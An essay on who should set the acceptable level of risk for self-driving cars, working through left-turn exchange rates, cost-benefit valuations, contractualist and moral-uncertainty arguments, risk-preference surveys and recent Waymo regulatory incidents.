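# Who Should Set the Acceptable Risk of Deployed AI: Moral Theory, Surveys or a Political Procedure

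## The trade-off between safety and mobility, and who might set it

Engineers can make self-driving cars safer in some ways that don't slow journeys, such as fitting better sensors. Other safety improvements make travel slower or less direct, so engineers have to choose between fewer injuries and greater mobility when they design how a car drives. This choice is called the safety-mobility trade-off. Philosophers, companies and regulators disagree about who should make the final decision. A related dispute concerns AI models, whose developers can give up some capability for safety.

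The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2020), in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, introduces the trade-off with the unprotected left turn. Where traffic keeps to the right, a driver making this turn has to cross the oncoming lane with no signal to stop oncoming cars, and so waits for a gap. The turn is among the most dangerous ordinary manoeuvres. A car can avoid it by driving round the block, which takes longer. The risk of one turn is negligible for one driver, but across a large fleet it adds up to a number of injuries that the fleet's designers can predict.

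Suppose, to use invented numbers, that turning left causes one more injury per 10 million turns than taking the detour, that it saves 40 seconds, and that a fleet makes 1 million such turns a day. A person who made ten of these turns every day for sixty years would have roughly a 2 per cent chance of ever being in such an accident. The fleet makes 365 million turns a year, causing about 36 extra injuries and saving about 4 million hours. In a typical year, chance will move the injury count up or down by about six, which still leaves it far from zero.

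Dividing the hours by the injuries gives an exchange rate of about 111,000 hours of saved travel time per injury. A company that lets its cars turn left accepts one more injury for every 111,000 hours it saves its passengers, whether or not anyone there has calculated the rate.

The company can also allow the turn at some junctions and not others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the turns are at easy junctions, with one injury per 50 million turns, and half are at hard junctions, where the remaining injuries occur. The exchange rate is then about 556,000 hours saved per injury at the easy junctions and about 62,000 at the hard ones. If the cars avoid only the hard junctions, the fleet keeps half the time savings and avoids nine-tenths of the injuries. Most real design choices have intermediate options like this. The engineers have to find the point at which a further gain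 in speed adds too much risk, and the average for the whole fleet is a poor guide to that point.

An exchange rate between safety and mobility counts a broken wrist and a death alike unless someone weights them. It also doesn't show who gains and who loses. The passengers gain the time in 40-second amounts, while the injured person may be an oncoming motorcyclist. The rate also depends on the definition of mobility. Himmelreich's 2020 article defines it as the time a traveller needs to reach a destination. *Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) defines it as the efficiency of traffic, such as the average speed of the flow, which also takes in the delay to everyone queuing behind a car that hesitates at a junction. The 2018 paper adds other values that compete with safety or speed, including emissions and noise, which vary with how sharply a fleet accelerates and brakes.

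### How software turns many choices into one

Human drivers make the same trade-off, mostly without noticing. One driver turns left through a four-second gap in traffic, while another waits for a seven-second gap. Traffic law prohibits the extremes and leaves the rest to drivers, so the number of people hurt in left turns each year results from millions of separate judgements, and nobody chooses it. Himmelreich argues that automation changes this because every car with the same program approaches every crosswalk in the same way. A driving habit becomes a general policy, and a small difference in the program makes a large difference in the number of injuries.

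Programmers also have to specify what drivers can judge by feel. To turn "slow down if someone might step out" into code, they have to decide how much the car should slow, at what probability, and what to do about the car close behind. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023), an engineering paper on motion planning (the part of the software that picks the car's path and speed), describes a planner that weighs risk against progress along the route in a single calculation.

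A stripped-down version of that idea shows where the exchange rate sits. Let the program score each option by adding the hours it loses to its expected injuries multiplied by a weight, λ, and then take the option with the lowest score:

score = hours lost + λ × expected injuries

Compared with the detour, the left turn loses no time and adds one ten-millionth of an injury, so its score is λ divided by 10 million. The detour adds no injuries and loses 40 seconds, or about 0.011 hours, so its score is about 0.011. In a program of this kind, a person enters the exchange rate λ, and the car turns left if λ is below about 111,000 and goes round the block if it is above that.

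Not all driving software contains such a number. Himmelreich's 2018 paper contrasts programs that follow explicit principles with programs that learn from examples, such as neural networks, and notes that the reasons for a learned choice are often hard to recover. A fleet that learned to drive from examples still has an exchange rate between safety and mobility, even if nobody chose it, and an analyst could estimate that rate from the fleet's journey times and injury records.

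Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has shown how one firm can shift the balance between safety and mobility for all its cars. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes a pedestrian in San Francisco who had barely cleared the front of a Waymo when it began to accelerate. He guessed correctly that the company had changed the programming. A senior director of product management told the newspaper that Waymo had been making its cars "confidently assertive", that it needed to do so to grow in such a busy city, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. In an interview published by the radio station WUKY (2025), the reporter added that Waymo denied any intention of bending the rules of the road. If so, the change stayed within the discretion that traffic law allows, which human drivers each exercise for themselves.

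### Everyday driving and crash dilemmas

Besides left turns, Himmelreich mentions merging onto a highway, driving through a crosswalk with poor visibility, and taking a short cut past a school. A merging car that waits for a long gap has more room for error but delays the cars behind it on the ramp. A route past a school may save a few minutes but also put the car among children.

The crosswalk is the easiest example to quantify. A parked lorry can hide a pedestrian from a car's sensors as well as from a driver. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, therefore argues that the car's approach speed should depend on how uncertain the scene is. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car braking from 20 miles an hour stops in less than half the distance it needs from 30. Driving the last 50 metres at 20 instead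 of 30 adds about two seconds to the passenger's trip. Whether to accept this delay at every obscured crosswalk in a city is a typical choice between safety and mobility, though it hardly looks like an ethical question.

Accident scenarios and the "trolley case" have dominated public and academic discussion of autonomous vehicles, rather than the trade-off between safety and mobility, according to the philosophers Basl and Behrends in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*. The trolley case is a thought experiment about whom to harm when someone is certain to be harmed. In a common version, a person appears in front of a car at the mouth of a tunnel, and the car can either run her over or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger.

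Himmelreich's 2018 paper argues that such a case requires an unavoidable collision, a car that can still direct the harm, and a certain outcome for each option. In a real vehicle, these conditions are hard to meet at once. If the car's systems have failed, it cannot avoid the collision, but it cannot direct the harm either. If the car works and is moving slowly enough to have options, the passenger would probably survive hitting the wall, so the choice is no longer between one life and another. At a speed that would kill the passenger, the car has hardly any time to steer. Himmelreich presents this as a worry rather than a proof, because it depends on engineering facts that philosophers cannot settle.

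Himmelreich does not rely on the more familiar but weaker complaint that crash dilemmas are too rare to matter. Over enough miles they will happen, and the software will do something in response. Freewheeling's blog post *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* cites Samuel Schwartz's calculation that if people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, one dilemma per 12 billion miles would still mean about 1,000 a year. That rate is an assumption, but the calculation is a fair reply to the complaint about rarity.

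At Schwartz's rate, a single company's cars would rarely face a dilemma. Waymo said in late 2025 that it was giving more than 1 million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County, CBS News reported. Assuming five miles a ride, that is 60 million miles a year, or one dilemma every 200 years. The same cars meet junctions and crosswalks on almost every trip. Everyday settings also affect how often dilemmas arise, because a car that approaches a crosswalk slowly can usually stop. An answer to the tunnel case, where every outcome is certain, is little help in weighing a one-in-10-million chance of injury against 40 seconds of travel time. In a popular article, Himmelreich calls extreme situations a distraction. The academic paper is milder and keeps a place for them in teaching and moral theory, which seems the better-supported position.

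### Three questions that often run together

Disputes about self-driving cars tend to mix up the questions of what level of risk is right, who may set it, and who checks that the cars meet it.

The level depends on what counts as an acceptable risk, meaning one that remains after precautions and that someone judges tolerable given the benefits of taking it. A company or an authority can apply this judgement to a fleet by setting a risk threshold, a stated level of risk above which a system may not operate or must change. In the left-turn example, the threshold might allow cars to turn only where doing so saves at least 200,000 hours per expected injury, which would permit the easy junctions and rule out the hard ones.

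Two people can accept every figure in the example and still disagree about the 200,000, and neither need be mistaken. One has children who walk to school across a difficult junction, and the other works nights and rides home across the city. Political philosophers use the term reasonable pluralism for lasting disagreement about values among people reasoning in good faith, and Himmelreich attributes it to the complexity of the issues and to differences in people's experiences. Whoever sets the threshold therefore binds some people who think it wrong. Legitimacy is what gives a decision or a decision-maker the right to bind them. Even if a company chose exactly the exchange rate that a perfect analysis would recommend, the city's residents could still ask what entitled it to choose for them. Himmelreich's case for bringing in political philosophy starts from this difference between choosing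 well and having the right to choose.

Checking that cars follow a rule is a separate job from setting it. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and nobody in the industry argues for a different rule, but Waymo's cars drove past stopped buses. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the company updated its software and recalled 3,067 vehicles, that the violations continued, and that the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation.

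All three questions arose together in California in November 2026. On 5 November, three driverless Waymos entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo stopped its commercial freeway rides in every other market the same day (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

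The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety", and its spokesman said that the ban would last until Waymo had shown effective corrective action. He did not say what rate of incursions would be low enough. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports Waymo's own figure of 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. The two sides are measuring against different standards, and both could be right, since a fleet can be safer than human drivers overall and still handle construction zones badly.

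The department had the authority to decide for California, but its order had no force in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the company decided. The state's new rules also give local emergency officials some authority, because they can order driverless cars out of an area during an incident, Sierra Daily News reports. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo has to prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes, and the department will review what it submits.

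Driving into a closed lane is a malfunction, but the remedy was a deliberate trade-off between speed and safety, because passengers who had been taking the freeway now have to use other roads. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that Waymo next issued a recall on 20 November, again for the whole fleet, over closed freeway lanes and junctions where traffic is directed by hand. The company is carrying out the recall by software update while the taxis stay in service.

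### Five candidates

There are five main proposals for who or what should set the balance. The first is moral theory, in which a philosopher derives the balance from a general principle, as a utilitarian would by asking which policy produces the most happiness overall. The second is preference elicitation, which means asking people what they want, or inferring it from what they do, and setting the cars to match. The third is a political procedure, in which a collective decision is made under set rules by people who answer to those bound by it. The fourth would leave the choice to passengers and companies, so that riders choose a faster or more cautious car, perhaps for a fee, and firms compete to supply it. The fifth would have a legislature delegate the decision to expert regulators, who would set a threshold based on technical evidence and keep unsafe vehicles off the road.

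## The case for deriving the level from moral theory

Some trade-offs between safety and mobility are mistakes, whoever chooses them. Suppose the fleet in the left-turn example turns only at the hard junctions and drives round the block at the easy ones. If it turned only at the easy junctions instead, its passengers would save just as much time and the turns would injure one-ninth as many people. We can tell that the second policy is better without a survey or a vote.

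People who want moral theory to set the level think reasoning can go further and narrow the choice to a small range, or even to one number. They can add that residents who vote or answer a survey still have to work out what they think is right, and that disagreement about an answer doesn't prove there isn't one. Their difficulty is that moral theorists narrow the choice in several different ways.

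### Pricing the left turn

A utilitarian would weigh the well-being passengers gain from the saved hours against the well-being injured people lose. Governments use a rougher version, cost-benefit analysis, which converts both into money. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a presentation for grant applicants, values travel time at $21.80 per person-hour and a death at $13.7 million, both in 2024 dollars.

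The $13.7 million is the value of a statistical life, meaning the total people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,370 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they value a statistical life at $13.7 million. The U.S. Department of Transportation notes that the term has often caused misunderstanding, because the figure is the price of reducing risk, not of life as such. The department updates the figure for changes in prices and incomes, and its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now lists $14.2 million for 2025.

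At $21.80 an hour, the 111,000 hours that the left turn saves per injury are worth about $2.4 million. Whether that is a good bargain depends on the injury. FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026), from the federal agency that regulates trucks and buses, assigns each grade of injury a fraction of a statistical life. Applied to $13.7 million, the fractions give these values:

| Injury | Fraction of a statistical life | Value | Is the left turn worth it? |
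|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $41,000 | Yes |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $644,000 | Yes |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.4 million | Yes |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.6 million | No |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.1 million | No |
| Fatal | 1 | $13.7 million | No |

The saved time outweighs a serious injury but not a severe one. At the hard junctions, however, it is worth only about $1.3 million per injury, which is too little to outweigh even a serious injury. At the easy junctions it is worth about $12 million, enough to outweigh any injury short of death. FMCSA also counts medical bills, lost work and other costs, which would raise all the injury values used here somewhat.

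Nobody knows in advance which injury a turn will cause, so an analyst would use an average. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2024) recommends $229,800 in 2023 dollars for an injury of unknown severity. At that value, the left turn is worth about ten times what it costs. A company should then accept an injury for as little as 11,000 hours saved, so its cars would turn left at the hard junctions too.

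But that average covers every kind of crash, and a car that turns across a motorcyclist's path probably does more damage than a typical bump in a queue. If every injury were either minor or fatal, the turn would stop being worthwhile once about one in six injuries was fatal, or about one in ten at the hard junctions. Counting crashes without weighing them by severity can also mislead in other cases. Lundgren (2020) points out in *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically* that a roundabout normally has more crashes than an ordinary junction, but most of them are minor.

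The value of the time, like the value of the injury, is unsettled. The $2.4 million is based on one passenger per car. With the department's average of 1.52 people, it becomes $3.7 million, just enough to outweigh a severe injury. The department also values an hour of business travel at $33.50 and an hour of personal travel at $19.40, in 2023 dollars. An analyst who applied those figures separately would accept a severe injury to a motorcyclist if the passengers were traveling for business, but not if they were traveling for personal reasons.

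A more basic doubt is whether saving 40 seconds is worth anything. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016) acknowledges research suggesting that very small savings may have negligible benefits. If that research is right, most of the $2.4 million disappears. The guidance still values every minute equally, because there is no persuasive evidence of where a cut-off would lie and because the effects of any policy consist of many small changes. It describes its values as a useful framework rather than precise science.

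Cost-benefit analysts also have to decide whether it matters who gains and who loses. Transportation for America (2022), a campaign group, criticizes slip lanes, which let cars turn without stopping but take them across a marked pedestrian crossing. Drivers save time, while pedestrians, who in most American cities are more likely to be poor, bear the danger. An analyst could correct for this by giving more weight to gains and losses that fall on poorer people, but the department's 2024 guidance recommends no method for doing so.

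The Biden and Trump administrations disagreed about such weights. Viscusi (2025), in *Circular A-4 peer review comments and guidance for future revisions*, recounts that both parties used the 2003 version of the government's general rules for cost-benefit analysis for 21 years. The Biden administration then issued a version that included weights, and the Trump administration revoked it after little more than two months of use. Whether a dollar matters more to a poor person is partly a moral question, so arithmetic alone can't settle the dispute. A defender of moral theory would see that as a reason to do more moral theory.

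### RAND's case for deploying early

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, used the same kind of addition in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) to ask when self-driving cars should go on sale. Their model compared road deaths under different launch dates in 500 scenarios. Launching sooner saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios and in the long term in all of them, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), an article about the report.

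Two scenarios illustrate the reasoning. In the first, cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, improve as they cover more miles, and are about 90 per cent safer by 2035. In the second, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, and sales start in 2040. By 2070, the early launch has saved 1.1 million American lives and the late launch 580,000.

The comparison treats all deaths alike. Crashes with early self-driving cars would kill some people who would have lived if regulators had waited, and the model subtracts those deaths from the larger number that the cars prevent. Kalra did not recommend the lowest bar. She thought the right answer probably lay somewhere in between, because a backlash against one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than a delay would. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving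 vehicles, and said that this had not influenced the report.

Neither scenario happened. Nobody could buy such a car in 2020, and companies instead started small robotaxi fleets in a few cities and expanded them. Waymo's fleet is now far above RAND's 10 per cent bar. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports Waymo's calculation that it had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, with a wider gap for pedestrians and cyclists.

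This record supports the claim that imperfect cars can prevent many injuries. It doesn't show that putting cars on the road early made them improve, because there is no similar fleet that stayed in testing to compare them with. It also contains little information about deaths, on which the cost-benefit verdict depends heavily. At the usual American rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance.

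Later events have supported Kalra's worry about a backlash. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in the city tripled as its fleet grew, even though the rate per mile fell. A utilitarian would look at the rate, but residents may notice the total. California's freeway ban also followed only a few incidents. Being safer than human drivers also doesn't settle whether a fleet should make the left turn, since the fleet could be safer with or without it.

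### Comparing people one at a time

Many philosophers object to adding up small gains until they outweigh a grave loss. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a man called Jones who is trapped under equipment in a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer stands to lose anything comparable. His reasoning is an example of contractualism, the view that we should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On this view, each person's objection has to stand on its own, so the viewers can't pool theirs.

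The left turn resembles the football match because each passenger gains only 40 seconds. But Jones is already in pain, whereas an oncoming motorcyclist will probably never be hurt. Contractualists disagree about how much this difference matters.

Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), argues for judging each person's prospects beforehand, which philosophers call the ex ante view. A vaccine that improves every child's chances is justifiable to each child, even if a few will do badly. Someone who makes ten left turns a day for sixty years saves about 100 days of travel and runs a 2 per cent chance of an accident. That looks like a good deal if the likely injury is a broken wrist, but a bad one if it is death, because a 2 per cent chance of losing 40 years is an expected loss of about 290 days.

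Now suppose the motorcyclist never rides in a robotaxi but encounters ten of them making turns each day. If she bears all the risk of those turns, she has the same 2 per cent chance of an accident and saves no time. An ex ante contractualist would compare her prospects with those of any one passenger. If that passenger gains 100 days, the answer again depends on how bad the injury is. A passenger who makes one turn a day gains only ten days and has a much weaker claim against her. Doubling the number of passengers doubles the benefit in a cost-benefit analysis but doesn't affect the ex ante view, which still compares her with one passenger at a time. The ex ante view is therefore stricter than cost-benefit analysis when many people gain a little and the risk falls heavily on a few, such as those who pass a hard junction every day.

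The alternative, the ex post view, is to judge the harm to whoever is hurt. The company can't know in advance which 36 or so people its left turns will injure each year. But if one of them loses a leg, that loss is far greater than any passenger's loss of 40 seconds, so the cars should take the detour at every junction. In his 1998 book Scanlon held that a low probability of harm doesn't weaken the victim's complaint, though it does affect how much care others have to take. He later moved towards the ex ante view.

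The ex post view risks ruling out too much, because building a bridge or running an ambulance service will also kill someone eventually. Its defenders can reply that banning everything dangerous would heavily burden everyone, whereas banning one manoeuvre would burden each passenger very little. The view would then allow ambulance services but still prohibit the left turn.

The ex ante view, by contrast, can seem to allow too much. A lottery that chose one person for a lethal medical experiment might improve everyone's prospects before the draw. Frick answers that a policy must be justifiable at every stage, and that after the draw nobody could justify the experiment to the loser. The left turn passes this test because a company never knowingly sends a car at a particular person.

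### Getting something back for the risk

Lundgren summarises the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's position as the view that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, which specific conditions can override. In Hansson's own work, the main condition is that the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Ordinary driving can meet this condition, because drivers endanger each other and all of them get to travel.

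A robotaxi's left turn fits the condition less well. The turn saves the passenger time but does nothing for the motorcyclist, and often the car has no passenger. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are empty, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

Hansson's view conflicts with cost-benefit analysis in the case of an empty car. If the detour is a quarter of a mile, it costs the company 14 cents at the Department of Transportation's 2024 figure of 56 cents a mile for running a car. A one-in-10-million chance of an average injury has an expected cost of about 2 cents, so a cost-benefit analyst would let the empty car turn left. On Hansson's view, the company would need to explain what the motorcyclist gets in return for bearing a risk that saves the company 14 cents.

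It could answer that she benefits from the fleet as a whole. If robotaxis replace human drivers who would have hit her more often, she is safer with them on the road, even with the left turns. Waymo's record with pedestrians and cyclists supports this. But she would be safer still if the same fleet took the detour. Hansson's condition gives different results depending on whether the system is the fleet or the turn, so he would have to say which before anyone could derive a number from it.

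Berkey applies a related idea of fairness to crashes in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*. He argues that companies should not program cars to systematically favor their occupants over people in other vehicles. Wealthier people will probably get self-driving cars first, so such programming would shift risk onto poorer people. Berkey is writing about protecting occupants from injury, but his argument seems at least as strong when occupants would gain only time.

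### Doubts about the theories and the right to be wrong

These views lead to different policies for the same fleet. For an injury of average severity, a cost-benefit analyst would allow the left turn at every junction. An ex ante contractualist might allow it only at easy ones, and an ex post contractualist would send every car round the block. Philosophers disagree about which theory is correct, and a critic can object that a company or regulator has no right to act on any of them.

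One reply is that people can make reasonable decisions without knowing which moral theory is right, just as they do without knowing whether it will rain. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord develop this idea in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). The simplest method is to score each option on each theory, multiply each score by the theory's probability of being correct, and add up the results for each option. The table below uses invented scores and gives cost-benefit analysis a 60 per cent chance of being right and the ex post view 40 per cent.

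| Policy | Cost-benefit score | Ex post score | Weighted total | Weighted total if ex post scores are ten times larger | Weighted total using rankings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left everywhere | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Turn left at easy junctions | 6 | 9 | 7.2 | 39.6 | 1.0 |
| Never turn left | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 40.0 | 0.8 |

The compromise has the highest weighted total even though it isn't the best option under either theory, and supporters of both can consider it fairly good. This is a strength of the method, and it shows that people can still reach a decision when they are uncertain about moral theory.

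But this result depends on the assumption that 10 points on one theory matter as much as 10 points on the other. If an injury on the ex post view is a wrong ten times as grave, the detour narrowly wins. An analyst who distrusts such comparisons can use only the rankings, giving two points for first place and one for second, but then turning left everywhere wins. The analyst can't work out from the two theories which method to use. Someone also has to choose the 60 and the 40, and people who disagreed about the exchange rate may well disagree about those too.

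Another objection, which would apply even if philosophers agreed, is that people are sometimes entitled to act on their own judgement when it is mistaken, as Jeremy Waldron argued in *A Right to Do Wrong* (1981). A woman may ride a motorcycle for pleasure even if a careful weighing of the risks would favour the bus, and having the better argument doesn't give anyone else the right to stop her. A city might likewise be entitled to cars that are faster or slower than the best theory would recommend.

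But the motorcyclist mainly endangers herself. Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, argue that people must avoid a means of travel that puts others at significantly higher risk when another is equally available and comparable in cost and effectiveness. They think a slightly stronger version of this principle best explains why drunk driving is wrong. A drunk driver who sincerely believes he is safe is mistaken, and he has no right to risk other people's lives on that mistake. They add that their principle doesn't forbid motorcycling merely because it is dangerous to the rider.

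The left turn is a less clear case than drunk driving. The detour takes 40 seconds, and the added risk may be too small to be significant. Bhargava and Berkey suggest that an increase of even 5 or 10 per cent would be significant if it affected a large population. Waymo's figures imply about 3.4 injury crashes per million five-mile trips, so one left turn at the example's rate would add about 3 per cent to the risk of a trip, and two would add more than 5 per cent.

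The drunk-driving comparison is strongest against a passenger in a hurry or a company that wants faster cars, because their mistakes would endanger other people. It is weaker against the residents of a city who decide together how much risk to impose on one another, because the people in danger help decide. Even then, if most residents ride in the cars, they could vote for a level of risk that is bad for the minority who walk.

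## The case for measuring what people want

The value of a statistical life already rests on what people will pay to avoid small risks, not on a moral theory. Supporters of preference elicitation would settle the whole trade-off between safety and mobility the same way, by measuring how much risk people want to take for a faster journey. The people who ride in the cars or walk in front of them will be affected by the result, and they know better than a philosopher what saving ten minutes or breaking a leg would mean to them.

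Researchers can infer these preferences from what people do (revealed preferences) or ask about them directly (stated preferences). They had tried both methods on other technologies decades before the first robotaxi.

### Reading preferences from behaviour

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineering dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared the deaths from various activities with the money value of their benefits. Otway and Cohen explain in *Revealed Preferences* (1975) that he assumed accident records reveal a consistent pattern in the deaths a society tolerates, and that this pattern lasts long enough to guide later decisions. People seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as electric power. The acceptable risk also seemed to grow with the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as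 valuable could be eight times as dangerous.

The factor of 1,000 would matter a great deal for robotaxis, because a passenger chooses the ride and an oncoming motorcyclist does not. Suppose passengers would accept one injury among themselves for every 10,000 hours saved. Starr's factor would require 10 million hours saved for each injured motorcyclist. The left turn in the example saves only 556,000 hours per injury even at the easy junctions, so the cars would never make the turn.

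Otway and Cohen reworked Starr's data and could not reproduce his results. Part of the evidence for the cube rule came from miners' wages, which rose with the accident rate. Since miners would earn a wage even in a perfectly safe pit, Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as pay for the work itself, and the relation was then close to a straight line. For other voluntary activities, risk grew with roughly the 1.8th power of benefit, and for imposed risks with roughly the sixth. Doubling the benefit would then justify about 3.5 times the voluntary risk but 64 times the imposed risk. The curve for imposed risks rested on three data points, and it crossed the curve for voluntary ones, so no fixed multiple separated the two.

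Starr had been more careful than many of his readers. In January 1970, he wrote from UCLA to the biologist Joshua Lederberg, who had criticised him in a newspaper column. Starr said he had wanted to describe the balance that society had struck in practice, not to establish or advocate any values.

Even a perfect record of behaviour would show only what people put up with, given what they knew and could afford. Otway and Cohen note that American car travel grew about sevenfold while disposable incomes grew about fourfold. People may have driven more because they could buy cars, not because they had judged the risk acceptable. Waymo's million rides a month in California are similarly limited as evidence. They show that many passengers accept the risk to themselves, but not what the cyclists alongside would accept.

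### Asking people directly

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate 30 activities and technologies for their benefits, their present risks and the level of risk that would be acceptable.

The women thought most of the present risks were too high. Starr's method could not have produced that answer, because it treats the risks a society lives with as risks it has accepted. The women saw little connection between how risky an activity was and how much good it did, but they would have accepted more risk from activities with greater benefits, which partly supports Starr. They also tolerated more risk when it was voluntary, as Starr had found, and when it was familiar, controllable or well understood.

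Related studies found large gaps between the public and experts. League members and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item on the list, while a group of risk experts ranked it twentieth. Some of this gap is error. People who were asked how often various causes of death occur tended to overestimate dramatic causes such as tornadoes and underestimate quiet ones such as strokes. But someone may know that one accident that kills a thousand people has the same death toll as a thousand separate deaths, and still dread the accident more. A regulator who corrected every departure from the death count would therefore override people's values as well as their mistakes.

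A robotaxi is unfamiliar, its passengers can't control it, and the pedestrians around it never agreed to its presence. If the psychologists are right, we should expect people to demand more safety from it than from a human driver.

### How safe the cars would have to be

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept different levels of traffic risk. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for respondents to find them equally tolerable. Half the respondents wanted a risk about 100 times lower than the current one.

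Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan ran three studies with 4,566 participants, published in 2021, to find the reasons. These included a general distrust of algorithms and most people's belief that they drive better than average. If you think you are among the best drivers, a car that is 20 per cent safer than the average driver seems less safe than driving yourself.

British respondents were less demanding. *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, by Suraci, describes a December 2024 survey of a representative sample of 1,000 people by the consultancy DG Cities. The survey compared self-driving cars with the British legal benchmark, a careful and competent driver, who is better than average. It found that 3.7 per cent of people would use a car that was slightly less safe than this driver. The share rose to 36.8 per cent for a car that was equally safe, 56.5 per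 cent for one that was slightly safer, and about three-quarters for one that was much safer. A simple majority rule would therefore require cars to be slightly safer than the benchmark, while a three-quarters rule would require them to be much safer.

Most of the same people underestimated how dangerous the roads already are. In 2023, 29,711 people died or suffered serious injuries on British roads, but 92 per cent of respondents guessed a lower figure, and the average guess was 11,402. In a second survey, in February 2025, support for introducing the cars widely almost doubled if they would cut these casualties by 10 per cent instead of leaving them unchanged. Someone who believed the average guess would have pictured about 1,100 fewer casualties a year, when the real reduction would be nearly 3,000.

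Suraci sees the knowledge gap as a chance to build support for self-driving cars, since people who knew the true figure might value the improvement more. But the error could also lead people to accept more danger than they realise, as when someone agrees to a car "as safe as" a human driver while thinking of 11,402 casualties. A survey that doesn't tell people the facts measures their ignorance along with their preferences.

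These surveys also leave out mobility. Respondents say how safe the cars should be, but not how much slower they would let the cars drive to make them that safe. Anyone can ask for a much safer car when they don't have to give anything up for it. To establish how much extra travel time people would accept for fewer injuries, a researcher would have to present the two together, and probably give people time to think, as the British government's deliberative workshops did.

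### What people want in a crash

The best-known studies are about crash dilemmas. Far more people have been surveyed about these than about left turns, even though they occur far less often. In 2015 Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys with 1,928 Americans. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints their 2016 paper with annotations.

In the first survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, average approval fell to 23 per cent. Another survey asked people to imagine riding with a family member and to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to buy two kinds of car. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. People thought it was right for a car to sacrifice its passengers to save more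 lives and wanted others to have such cars, but they didn't want to ride in one.

Economists call this a social dilemma because each person gains by leaving the sacrifice to others. The usual remedy is a law that binds everyone, but respondents' average support for enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale in every version of the question. The median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. The researchers concluded that regulation might lead to more deaths by delaying safer cars. RAND made a similar argument about waiting for near-perfect cars. The researchers also warned that they had measured public opinion when the issue was very new, and that the gap might not last.

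In 2016, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened the Moral Machine, a website that surveyed people around the world. Each visitor saw 13 dilemmas and chose which of two people or groups a car should kill, according to *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024). Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018, using almost 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. For each characteristic, they calculated how much more often visitors spared characters who had it than characters with the opposite one. The difference was 0.58 for humans over pets, 0.51 for more lives over fewer and 0.49 for the young over the old. A difference of 0.49 means that visitors spared the younger side about three times in four.

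Visitors also favoured people of high social status, by 0.35, and women over men, by 0.12. The pattern varied between regions, and people in East Asia gave much less priority to the young. Visitors chose to take part and were disproportionately young men, although Awad and colleagues found that age, sex, income and politics made little difference to the answers.

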